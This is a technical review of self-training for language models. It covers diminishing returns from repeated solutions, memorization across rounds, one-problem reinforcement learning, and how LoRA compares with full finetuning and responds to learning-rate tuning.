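Ten correct programs for one task share the same input format and special cases, and often the same algorithm, so after the first few a model learns little more from the rest. Ten solutions to one maths problem also share a final answer, which a model can memorize without learning the reasoning.

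Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several people in each household, because relatives tend to give similar answers. With n households, m people in each and a correlation of ρ between relatives' answers, the survey is worth as much as

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent interviews. If problems are the households, solutions are the people and ρ is 0.5, the 23,420 programs are worth about 4,260 independent examples. Sampling 20 solutions per problem instead of 10 raises this by only 5%, while doubling the number of problems doubles it. Training a model is not the same as averaging survey answers, so the formula shows why the returns shrink but not how quickly.

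Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, measured the effect on GSM8K's 7,473 training questions. They finetuned LLaMA models on the human-written solutions, then had each finetuned model write up to 100 solutions per question. They dropped the wrong ones and any that repeated another's list of equations. Finally, they finetuned the original pretrained model on the human solutions plus the new ones, a procedure they call *rejection-sampling finetuning*. The number of different solutions per question grew slowly:

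| Samples per question | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-33B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 1.74 | 1.28 |
| 25 | 2.93 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 5.25 | 2.78 |

The counts must include the human solution, since a single sample can add at most one solution. The 7B model therefore turned 100 samples, 53 of them correct, into about four new solutions. Even that overstates the variety, because 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 counted as different equations. Keeping the duplicates didn't improve accuracy, and removing them gave better results for three of the four models tested.

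### What a larger model changes

A larger model solves more of the training problems, so more of them enter the training set. Singh and colleagues found that the smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger one's solutions than from its own, probably because they covered more questions. Larger models are often better verifiers too, as the 2024 measurements of the generation-verification gap showed for base models, but they also memorize faster.

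Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (*Memorization Without Overfitting*, 2022) trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They counted a token as memorized if it was the model's top prediction. Larger models needed fewer passes over the data to memorize 90% of it, even at the same learning rate. They also memorized more before overfitting began, which the team defined as the first epoch in which perplexity on unseen text rose. Faster memorization therefore doesn't have to reduce generalization. The measure also counts tokens that a model predicts correctly because it understands the text, which probably favours larger models.

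Studies of finetuning found the same trend. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), the memorization rate followed a power law in model size for models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) used an attack that uses a model's loss on a text to guess whether the text was in its training data. The attack worked better on larger models, both after full finetuning and after LoRA, which trains a small addition to frozen weights.

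*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* compared Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The larger ones generally scored higher on test problems, but their perplexity on test solutions rose much further when training ran too long. They also did best at lower learning rates.

Small training sets also speed up memorization. *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) finetuned on sets of 256, 512 and 1,024 examples and found that memorization rose most steeply with the smallest set. A large model with a small training set is therefore most likely to memorize within a few passes. This may do little harm in a single finetuning run, but in repeated self-training the model also generates the next training set, for problems it has already memorized.

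### How memorization weakens the next training set

Yuan and colleagues' largest model shows the problem. The table gives results in per cent, apart from the counts of different solutions:

| Model | Test accuracy, human solutions only | Correct samples on training questions | Different solutions per question | Test accuracy, with sampled solutions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9 | 53.3 | 5.25 | 41.7 |
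| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6 | 60.8 | 5.19 | 47.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0 | 62.5 | 5.26 | 49.1 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0 | 71.6 | 5.29 | 54.8 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6 | 88.7 | 2.78 | 54.5 |

The four smaller models gained 5 to 6 points from their own solutions, while the 33B model gained nothing. Its accuracy was 34 points higher on training questions than on test questions, compared with a 17-point gap for LLaMA-7B. The comparison between training and test accuracy is rough because the team sampled training answers at a temperature of 0.7 but took only the most likely test answer. Still, the 33B model had apparently memorized many of the human solutions, so its correct samples mostly repeated them.

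A correctness filter can't distinguish recalled solutions from newly worked out ones, so the share of accepted answers rises while the training set gains almost nothing new.

Training on solutions pooled from all five models partly solved the problem, raising the 33B model's accuracy to 57.9%. The model's own solutions contributed very little to the pool. Increasing its sampling temperature to 1.0 produced 4.77 different solutions per question instead of 2.78, but Yuan and colleagues did not train on them. For a 65-billion-parameter model, solutions pooled from the four smaller models gave no gain over human solutions alone. The team suggests that better models have already learned more reasoning in pretraining and so benefit less from extra examples.

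### Why ReST-EM did not lose its gains with size

ReST-EM's gains were larger for the larger PaLM 2 model by 0.4 points on MATH and 0.8 points on APPS, which seems to contradict these results. Differences this small could come from variation between training runs, so it is safer to conclude only that the gains did not shrink, even though the larger model started from a higher score and had fewer errors left to fix.

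The choice of baseline doesn't explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues used a demanding one, a model already trained on human solutions. But the gain over the pretrained model with worked examples in its prompt also shrinks with model size, from 30.7 points for LLaMA-7B to 18.9 for LLaMA-33B.

A more likely explanation is that Yuan and colleagues' generators had already trained on human solutions to the questions they then sampled for. ReST-EM's first generator was the pretrained model, so its solutions to the training problems were closer to its attempts at a new problem. ReST-EM's accuracy on APPS fell from the second round on, when its generators had also trained on the problems.

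The tasks also differed. On GSM8K, the 33B model answered nearly 90% of training samples correctly. MATH and APPS are harder and left the larger PaLM 2 model more to learn. Singh and colleagues found the biggest gains on MATH problems that the original model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024), which studied translation and summarization, likewise found that the effect of more finetuning data depends heavily on the task.

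Model size alone is therefore a poor guide to how many rounds will help. If the gap between training and validation accuracy is wide and the number of different correct solutions per problem is falling, the generator is probably recalling its training data.

### How long to train between rounds

The number of epochs in each round determines how much the generator memorizes before it produces the next training set. Sanders, Henter and colleagues (2026) tested this on a text-to-speech model in *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis*. The aim was to control a sentence's emotion or which word is emphasized. Only a small share of the recordings had labels for these, so the model labelled the rest, trained on all of them and then labelled them again.

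The team trained for 3, 10 or 50 epochs between relabellings and scored the labels on held-out recordings using F1. This score combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect labels. With emphasis labels for 1% of the data, 50 epochs cut F1 from about 0.45 to 0.24. On the emotion task, 50 epochs led to much worse labels than the first model produced. Ten epochs gave the steadiest results, though three were sometimes better in late rounds.

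This probably happened because the model learned its own wrong labels so thoroughly that it reproduced them at the next relabelling. With fewer epochs, it had learned the common patterns but not yet the individual mistakes.

The numbers don't apply to language models. The speech model learned from scratch, with 100 epochs on the labelled data before the first relabelling, while a pretrained language model can memorize a small set in far fewer passes. The labels also had no outside check, so the experiment is closest to self-training with a weak verifier. With exact answer checking, wrong answers can't build up in the same way, although training for too long can still reduce the variety of correct answers. Sanders and colleagues leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

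Their final step is also useful for text. They found the round with the best labels on held-out data and trained a fresh model on those labels, which keeps the improved data but not the weights trained through every earlier round. In the test with 5% of the emotion labels, listeners preferred this model to one trained on a single round of labels in 63% of comparisons.

### Reinforcement learning with one problem

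Training on a small number of problems does not always lead to overfitting. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 72.8%. Training instead on a single problem about a circle raised the score to 73.6%, the same as training on 1,209 problems. These scores come from the checkpoints with the best test averages, so they are somewhat optimistic.

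The model solved the sail problem almost every time before step 100, yet its average score on six maths tests rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. For the circle problem, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Clear overfitting appeared only after about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, when the model's reasoning on that problem turned into gibberish in several languages. Its answers to test problems still stayed readable and accurate.

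The main difference from rounds of finetuning is that the model writes new answers at every step. Each step used 1,024 fresh samples, so by step 1,400 the model had trained on about 1.4 million answers to one problem. Ordinary finetuning keeps raising the probability of the exact wording in a stored solution, even after the model can solve the problem. GRPO has no stored wording to reproduce. It weights each answer by

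(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

where the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all eight answers in a group are right, every weight is zero and the reward gives no push in any direction. If seven are right and one is wrong, the right ones get a weight of +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. Once the model has mastered the problem, nearly all of the signal comes from its occasional mistakes.

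Training also included an *entropy loss*, which encourages the model to spread its probability over more tokens. This keeps the answers varied and produces occasional errors for GRPO to correct. Without it, the model improved little after step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling at a temperature of 1.0 added another 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the entropy loss makes the model explore new ways of answering, while training on the one known problem penalizes those that lead to mistakes.

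Fresh samples explain why the model could train for so long, but not why a single problem taught it so much. Much of the gain came from abilities the model already had. These are its MATH-500 scores after different interventions, in per cent:

| Intervention | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0 |
| The sail problem and a model-written solution in the prompt, no training | 59.0 |
| Entropy loss alone, 20 steps | 63.4 |
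| Reward for putting the final answer in a box, whether right or wrong | 65.4 |
| Reward for the right answer to the sail problem | 72.8 |
| Reward for right answers to 1,209 problems | 73.6 |

The untrained model put its final answer in the required box 60% of the time, and about 40% of its answers ended in repetition. Training it to finish properly accounted for about 29 points of the 37-point gain. Rewarding right answers added another 7.4 points, so the model did learn something from the problem beyond format, but this was a small part of the total gain.

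The number of problems mattered more where format was less of an obstacle. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 averaged gains of 6.9 points from one problem and 10.5 from sixteen, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged only 1.5 from one problem and 2.3 from all 1,209. The team trained only on maths problems, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, but training on the circle problem also raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%.

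In a later paper, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reinforcement learning on one carefully chosen maths problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology.

Finetuning on stored texts can also work with a single problem if the texts vary enough. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained a model on critiques of 100 attempted solutions to one problem. The average benchmark score was 42.2 when ten different models wrote the attempts, but 38.7 or 37.6 when one model wrote them all. Pooled solutions also helped on GSM8K. However, the variety came from other models, which a developer relying on self-training alone doesn't have.

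Training on one problem therefore shows that a tiny training set can bring out ability the model already has without quick overfitting, as long as the model keeps generating new answers to train on. It is weak evidence that a small set can teach methods the model doesn't know. It also saves no computation, because the model still has to write over a thousand answers per step.

### Ways to limit overfitting on a small set

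The remedy that takes the least compute is to train for less time. Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, finetuned Llama-3-8B on Dolly, a set of varied instructions and answers. The model's score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to 80 open-ended questions from 1 to 10, fell quickly with more epochs.

Early stopping helped, and keeping the weights from growing or drifting helped further. The model scored 5.68 with early stopping alone, 5.84 with an added penalty on large weights, and 5.96 after also averaging its weights with the pretrained ones. The penalty and averaging together raised Qwen2-7B from 6.57 to 7.10 and Gemma-2-9B from 6.52 to 6.83. The Pangu team's merging between rounds works similarly, but uses the previous round's weights. Hao and colleagues tested a single finetuning run, not self-training, but averaging needs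 no extra data and is easy to try after any round.

The evidence for capping the number of solutions per problem is mixed. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) fixed the total at 300 examples and found the largest gain with three varied solutions to each of 100 problems. The gain fell with four or five solutions each, because the set then covered fewer problems. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) found almost no difference between 50 problems with one solution each and 10 problems with five. Its training sets had only 50 examples, which may be enough to teach a style of reasoning but too few for the range of problems to matter. A cap of a few solutions is therefore a sensible default, and it should be applied after removing near-duplicates so that the remaining solutions use different methods.

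New problems address the shortage if they are good enough. In *SPARQ* (2025), Gemma-2-9B wrote its own problems and solutions, starting from a seed dataset. Training on a filtered selection raised its MATH accuracy from 38% to 47%. Higher-quality data mainly helped on problems like those in training, while more diverse data helped on unfamiliar ones. Yuan and colleagues (2023), however, gained little or nothing from adding new questions.

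Variants of a few old problems may not help training as much as new problems would. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) generated synthetic GSM8K sets from different numbers of seed problems and found that a set's diversity correlated with the performance of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on it. A developer can compare the diversity of candidate sets before paying for a training run.

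If new problems aren't available, the developer can train the generator on different problems from the ones it will write solutions for. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs with Background Operators* (2024) splits the training set into K parts. With K = 5, each of five generators trains on 80% of the problems and writes solutions to the other 20%, so it can't recall their reference solutions. The student then trains on all the solutions. Each round takes six finetuning runs instead of one, five for the generators and one for the student. In later rounds the generators have to restart from the original weights, because the student has already trained on every problem.

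## Using LoRA instead of full finetuning

A developer can also try to limit overfitting by training fewer weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes the original model and trains a small addition to it. Most developers choose it to save memory. Mao, Ge and colleagues report in *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) that finetuning every weight of Llama-2 7B takes about 60 gigabytes of memory, while LoRA takes about 23. LoRA often preserves more of a model's other abilities than full finetuning does, but it doesn't reliably prevent overfitting, and its results depend heavily on the learning rate.

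### How LoRA works

A language model consists mostly of large weight matrices. Each matrix W turns a list of numbers x into a new list Wx. LoRA replaces an original matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Training changes A and B but never W₀. If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the *rank*. The constant α scales the change. Together, A and B form an *adapter*.

The adapter first computes Ax, which has only r numbers, and B then expands these into d numbers. A rank-16 adapter can therefore respond to only 16 learned features of its input, each a weighted sum of the input's numbers, and can shift the output in only 16 learned directions.

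A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. An adapter for it has 2 × 4,096 × r:

| Rank | Adapter parameters | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 131,072 | 0.8% |
| 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% |
| 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% |
| 2,048 | 16,777,216 | 100% |

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model behaves as it did before. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate η, full finetuning changes W by −ηG at each step. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, derive the LoRA equivalent, which for a small learning rate changes W by approximately

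−η (α/r)² (G AᵀA + BBᵀ G)

At the first step B is zero, so the weight update keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the r random directions in A. Step size also depends on α, the rank, and how large A and B have become. A learning rate that suits full finetuning therefore doesn't carry over to LoRA.

After training, the developer can add (α/r)BA to W₀ and discard the adapter. This is called *merging*, and it gives an ordinary model of the original size.

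### Why a small adapter can still memorize

LoRA might reduce overfitting because an adapter can change each matrix in only a few directions. A change that has to work for many training examples is more likely to capture something they share than the wording of any one of them. This argument is weaker when there are few examples.

Suppose a training set has 500 solutions of 300 tokens each, and the model's average loss on them is 0.5 nats per token. The total loss is 75,000 nats, so the model would need to store about 108,000 bits to reproduce every solution exactly. A single rank-16 adapter has 131,072 parameters, so it would need to store less than one bit in each, and a model typically has hundreds of these adapters. A model's own solutions would need even less storage, because it already assigns them high probability. An adapter therefore has enough room to memorize the set, though this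 doesn't prove that training will make it do so.

Baral, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models*, ran into this problem. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a few hundred problems from a university mathematics competition, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Their rank-8 adapters had 11.5 million trainable parameters, or 0.15% of the model. The losses were:

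| Step | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.928 |
| 200 | 0.210 | 0.374 |
| 400 | 0.054 | 0.555 |
| 600 | 0.014 | 0.616 |
| 800 | 0.013 | 0.787 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.826 |

Each step used four examples, so the lowest validation loss came after only one or two passes over the data. By step 1,000, the model reproduced its training solutions almost perfectly.

Accuracy worsened much less than the loss. The untrained model solved 64.7% of the competition problems, the model from step 1,000 solved 67.6%, and five models stopped at step 200 averaged 69.4%. These scores include problems from the training years (651 problems in total), so memorization probably inflates the longest run's score. On MATH-500, which was not in the training data, the models stopped early improved from 70.1% to 73.1%.

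The solutions came from a stronger model, so this isn't self-training. The team also didn't try full finetuning, which might have overfitted faster or slower. But the experiment shows that LoRA can overfit even when it trains only 0.15% as many parameters as the model has.

### When LoRA matches full finetuning

The best-known evidence that LoRA restrains a model comes from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2 7B on code and on maths, using both large instruction datasets and billions of tokens of raw text, and searched for a good learning rate for each method. These are accuracies in per cent:

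| Training data | Test | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code instructions | HumanEval | 35.8 | 41.7 | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Maths instructions | GSM8K | – | 62.4 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| Raw code | HumanEval | – | – | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Raw maths text | GSM8K | – | – | 20.3 | 29.3 |

High-rank LoRA matched or nearly matched full finetuning on the instruction data but fell well short on raw text. The two lower ranks were far behind on code. Part of the reason may be that full finetuning produced weight changes with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

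LoRA also did less damage to other abilities, which the team measured by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on code instructions, the fully finetuned model scored 41.4% and the rank-64 LoRA model scored 50.9%. After training on maths, the difference was much smaller, with 55.9% for full finetuning and 56.7% for rank-256 LoRA. The team judged that full finetuning gave the better balance between learning and forgetting for maths.

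The study also found that LoRA models wrote a wider range of solutions to programming problems, which could keep the data for later rounds of self-training more varied. But this variety didn't help the model solve more problems when given many attempts. At a sampling temperature of 0.8, full finetuning had a higher pass@k than rank-256 LoRA up to about 64 attempts, and after that the two were equal.

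The instruction datasets had over 100,000 examples, while a round of self-training often has a few thousand. A low rank is less of a handicap on a smaller dataset, as John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines argued in *LoRA Without Regret*, published on the company's research blog, *Connectionism*, in September 2025. According to Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the results, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, a well-configured LoRA can match full finetuning with about 67% of the computation.

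For each matrix, full finetuning needs three multiplications of similar size: one to compute the output, one to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and one to compute the gradient for the weights. LoRA saves computation by freezing the weights, which makes the third multiplication unnecessary. He et al. disagree and say that LoRA adds computation, especially on a single GPU, so the memory saving is the more dependable benefit.

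A reader's notes on the post, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, give the conditions for a match:

- The dataset is small or medium-sized, or the training is reinforcement learning, where each answer carries little information.
- The adapters cover the feed-forward layers as well as the attention layers.
- The batches aren't too large.
- The learning rate is about ten times the best rate for full finetuning.

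mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated the experiments with Qwen3-4B and also found that LoRA matched full finetuning when there was little data, in both ordinary finetuning and reinforcement learning. The best learning rate was again about ten times higher. The two accounts differ on whether rank matters here. The reader's notes give the same factor of ten at every rank, while mlsquare found that lower ranks needed lower rates in ordinary finetuning.

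If LoRA learns as much as full finetuning from a small dataset, it may also overfit as much. These results therefore support replacing full finetuning with LoRA to save computing resources, but not to prevent overfitting.

### How much the learning rate matters

A comparison of LoRA and full finetuning can favour either method if the developer tunes only one of them. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, using a model with about 400 million parameters that classified prompts as safe or unsafe. They trained it on 29,095 prompts with 15 random seeds per method, starting with conventional learning rates of 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full finetuning. At these rates, full finetuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%.

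They then tried six learning rates for each method, from one eighth to five times the conventional rate, and chose the best using separate validation data. The best rate for both was a quarter of the conventional one. With these rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full finetuning 84.1%, which were equivalent according to the team's statistical test. Tuning also reduced LoRA's standard deviation across seeds from 2.0 points to 0.7.

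LoRA was also more sensitive than full finetuning to learning rates that were too high. Its validation accuracy stayed between 86.3% and 86.9% from one eighth to one half of the conventional rate, then fell to 83.6% at the conventional rate and to 68.0% at five times that rate. Full finetuning still scored 83.2% at five times its own conventional rate. In more than 3,000 experiments, He and colleagues also found that LoRA and its variants were more sensitive to the learning rate than to other settings, and that a well-tuned standard LoRA matched or beat most of the variants.

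The gap between LoRA and full finetuning also depended on what the model had to write. With a text-generating model of the same size and conventional learning rates, full finetuning led by 2.7 points when the output was a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". When Alderete and colleagues added a one-sentence reason after the verdict in the training examples, LoRA reached 82.7% and full finetuning 82.6%. A meaningless sentence of the same length didn't help LoRA. Self-training usually uses full worked solutions, so LoRA may be at less of a disadvantage there than the single-word results suggest. But classifying prompts with a small model is very different from solving maths problems, and the team tuned the learning rates only for the model that didn't generate text.

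### Where LoRA falls short

In Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, the task was to follow a procedure through a whole conversation, such as booking a trip. The correct next step depended on what the customer had already said. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,912 synthetic conversations. Two other models then rated how well it carried out the procedure, on a scale from 1 to 5:

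| Judge | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.50 | 2.54 | 2.44 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.69 | 3.64 | 3.48 | 3.10 | 4.32 |

Full finetuning scored higher than LoRA with both judges, although the gap was much smaller when GPT-4.1 was the judge. The same pattern held for an 8-billion-parameter model on two other procedures. With Claude as the judge, rank-128 LoRA scored 4.14 and full finetuning 4.50 on technical support, and they scored 2.10 and 4.47 on a complicated insurance procedure.

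LoRA did worse than full finetuning on the travel task, even though it predicted held-out conversations better. The rank-32 LoRA model reached a validation loss of 0.81, compared with 0.89 for full finetuning. The two results probably differ because the loss is computed only on reference conversations, while in the test the model had to continue from its own replies, including its mistakes.

Dennis and colleagues argue that the task needs a high-rank weight change, so no learning rate could make LoRA work. They found that even the best possible rank-128 approximation of the weight changes from full finetuning captured only 43% to 51% of their total squared size. But this shows only that LoRA can't copy the particular change that full finetuning produced. A different, low-rank change might work equally well.

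The scores at different ranks also point to a training problem. The rank-128 adapter scored lower than the rank-16 adapter, even though it can represent any change the smaller one can, so the cause could be overfitting or a poor learning rate but not a lack of capacity. The team tried only one learning rate for LoRA, and the rank-32 model's validation loss started to rise after the third of 20 epochs. They chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss for full finetuning but don't say that they did the same for LoRA, so they may have tested an overfitted LoRA model. The gap on the insurance task is large enough that better tuning might not close it, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it would remain.

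LoRA can also do more harm than full finetuning to a model that already reasons well. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finetuned Qwen3-8B on competitive programming. Full finetuning on solutions by GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model with a different style, cut Qwen3-8B's score on the OJBench benchmark from 18.8% to 8.7%. When Qwen3-8B wrote the connecting phrases in the solutions and GPT-OSS-120B wrote the technical steps, full finetuning raised the score to 25.4%.

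The team also trained rank-8 LoRA adapters for nine epochs, expecting them to limit the damage by leaving most weights unchanged. Instead, scores dropped substantially on two programming benchmarks and were significantly worse than with full finetuning. The team suggests that adapting to a new style takes larger weight changes than a small adapter allows, and that small changes can have large effects in a reasoning model.

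The test conditions were unfavorable to LoRA. The main experiments used 80,000 examples and batches of 128, while *LoRA Without Regret* recommends smaller datasets and batches. The team doesn't report a separate learning rate for LoRA. A model's own solutions would also be closer to its usual style than another model's, which should reduce the conflict. Even so, a developer can't assume that LoRA is safer for a reasoning model.

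### Fresh, continuing and merged adapters

Over several rounds, a developer can treat the adapter in three ways. With four rounds at rank 16, they compare as follows:

| At the start of each round | What carries over | Highest possible rank of the total change |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the adapter and train a new one on the original model | Training data only | 16 |
| Continue training the same adapter | Data and weights | 16 |
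| Merge the adapter into the model and train a new one | Data and weights | 64 |

A fresh adapter amounts to restarting from the original model, and either of the other options amounts to continuing. Merging lets the total change grow, because after n rounds the weights are

W₀ + (α/r)(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₙAₙ)

and the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks. For four rank-16 adapters, this gives 16 + 16 + 16 + 16 = 64. The limit is a maximum, and the true rank may be lower. As Mao and colleagues point out, successive adapters can overlap. If each round trains on the same problems, a new adapter may largely repeat the changes in the previous one.

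Storing the adapters is manageable for a few rounds. The developer can place the four B matrices side by side and stack the four A matrices vertically, which gives a single rank-64 adapter with 524,288 parameters per 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. After many rounds, saving the merged model is simpler. Merging also resets the optimiser, which can make training unstable. ReLoRA, which repeatedly merges and restarts adapters, therefore raises the learning rate from zero after each merge.

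Merging gradually removes the restraint that LoRA was supposed to provide. One adapter can't change a matrix in more than 16 directions, but a long series of them can. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, give another reason for caution. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into directions, each with a strength. They found that LoRA adds strong new directions that are nearly unrelated to any in the original matrix, and called these *intruder dimensions*. A direction y in the trained matrix is an intruder if

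maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are the directions in the original matrix, ε is a chosen threshold, and the cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Full finetuning almost never produced intruders among the ten strongest directions.

Weakening the intruders after training restored much of the model's ability to predict ordinary text and barely affected the new task, so the intruders caused at least some of the forgetting. LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full finetuning, but with some choices of α and learning rate it caused more, even though accuracy on the new task was almost the same.

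When models were trained on several tasks in a row, intruder dimensions accumulated, and LoRA tended to forget more of the earlier tasks than full finetuning did. Self-training repeats one task, so successive changes may conflict less. The result is still a reason to test other abilities after every round, especially when the adapters accumulate.

### LoRA in repeated training

In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a new adapter from random starting values in every round, using the data from all rounds so far. The student models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained on maths and logic problems. In each round, the team selected 1,000 examples that suited the student's current weaknesses, and a stronger model, GPT-4o for most tasks, wrote new questions and answers based on them. The team chose the rank, learning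 rate and number of epochs on validation data, and kept the best checkpoint.

Choosing the examples on which the student was least certain generally worked best. Random selection needed 33% to 100% more data to match the best method's accuracy on each task. Like Zhou and colleagues' game-writing experiment, the setup combines a restart with accumulated data, but here a much stronger model wrote the answers. In self-training, a better student also has to write better answers for the next round. If that round starts with a fresh adapter, the student can pass on its improvement only through those answers.

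Two individuals have published logs of small LoRA experiments that are closer to self-training. In *Iterative Retry*, Qwen3-1.7B attempted maths problems, then received the instruction "try again carefully" for the ones it got wrong. The author kept the correct second attempts and trained a rank-16 adapter on them for 500 steps. Each round continued from the previous model. Accuracy on MATH-500 was:

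| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 38.0 | 48.1 | 52.5 | 50.9 |
| Change (points) | – | +10.1 | +4.4 | −1.6 |

The author concludes that two rounds are best and that the third overfitted because few correct retries remained. That is plausible, because a fixed number of steps repeats a small set more often. If each step used four examples, 500 steps would go through 400 examples five times but 50 examples 40 times. But the third round's drop is only eight questions out of 500, and the experiment used one random seed, so that round may have added nothing. The log also gives failure rates of 42% after the first round and 28% after the second, which don't match the accuracies in the table. The log has no run with full finetuning.

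*Adapting Noisy Student to the LLM Era*, the other log, trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on GSM8K, using reinforcement learning with rank-32 adapters. Training began with 164 problems. After each of the first two rounds, the model answered each of 374 further problems eight times, and the problems it solved at least once were added to the training set. Over three rounds, average accuracy across seven seeds rose from 84.1% to 88.0%. Six of the seven runs improved, mostly in the first two rounds, and the last round sometimes lowered accuracy. The test had only 100 problems, so each was worth a percentage point.

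An earlier version of the same experiment passed 87% to 100% of its training problems but only 9% to 14% of its test problems. The author blamed overfitting and responded by halving the learning rate, adding a penalty on large weights, stopping earlier and accepting more of the new problems. The author made all four changes at once, so we can't tell from the log which mattered. Truncated answers may also explain part of the low test score. A later run on programming problems started at 8% because most answers hit the length limit before the code was complete.

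### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies compares LoRA with full finetuning over several rounds of self-training on the same task. Shuttleworth and colleagues come closest, but they changed tasks between rounds, and the experiments in the two logs used only LoRA. These studies therefore don't show whether LoRA makes gains last longer.

A useful experiment would start with one model and about 1,000 problems with known answers, and run four rounds under five conditions:

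1. full finetuning that restarts from the original weights each round
2. full finetuning that continues from the latest weights
3. a fresh adapter each round
4. one adapter that continues through all rounds
5. a new adapter each round, with the earlier ones merged into the model

Each condition would get its own learning rate, chosen by the same search on validation problems. The researchers would measure accuracy on training and test problems, pass@32, the number of different correct solutions, and accuracy in another subject. They would also repeat the experiment with several thousand problems, since any advantage of LoRA might appear only when data is scarce.

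The experiment needs several seeds. Alderete and colleagues give a formula for the smallest difference that a comparison can reliably detect:

2.8 σ √(2/n)

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and n is the number of seeds per condition. If σ is 1.5 points, the smallest detectable difference is 3.4 points with three seeds, 2.7 points with five, and 1.5 points with fifteen. With five seeds, the experiment takes 100 training runs for each set of problems, plus the learning-rate search.

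A further control would train all five conditions on the same answers, generated by one shared model. In the main experiment, each condition's model generates its own training data, so a small difference in round 1 can grow. If LoRA did better only when trained on its own model's answers, the benefit would probably come from more varied or more accurate answers. If it also did better on shared data, LoRA's limit on weight changes would be the more likely cause.

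### Choosing the rank, learning rate and stopping point

A rank of 16 or 32 is a reasonable start for a few thousand examples, with adapters on both the feed-forward and attention layers. If accuracy stays low even on the training problems at every learning rate, the adapter may be too small, and rank 64 or 256 is worth trying. If training accuracy rises while validation accuracy stalls, shorter training or new problems are better options than a lower rank, which does not reliably fix this, as the rank-8 competition run shows. For long procedures, large datasets or models that already reason well, full finetuning is worth comparing directly with LoRA if there is enough memory.

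More of the tuning budget should go to the learning rate than to the rank. A good starting point is ten times the rate that works for full finetuning, but the search should cover values from about one eighth of that starting point to twice it. In Alderete and colleagues' experiment, a rate that was too high hurt LoRA's performance far more than one that was somewhat low, so when two rates score about the same, the lower one is safer. The developer should repeat a short search if the training set grows several times larger or the rank changes.

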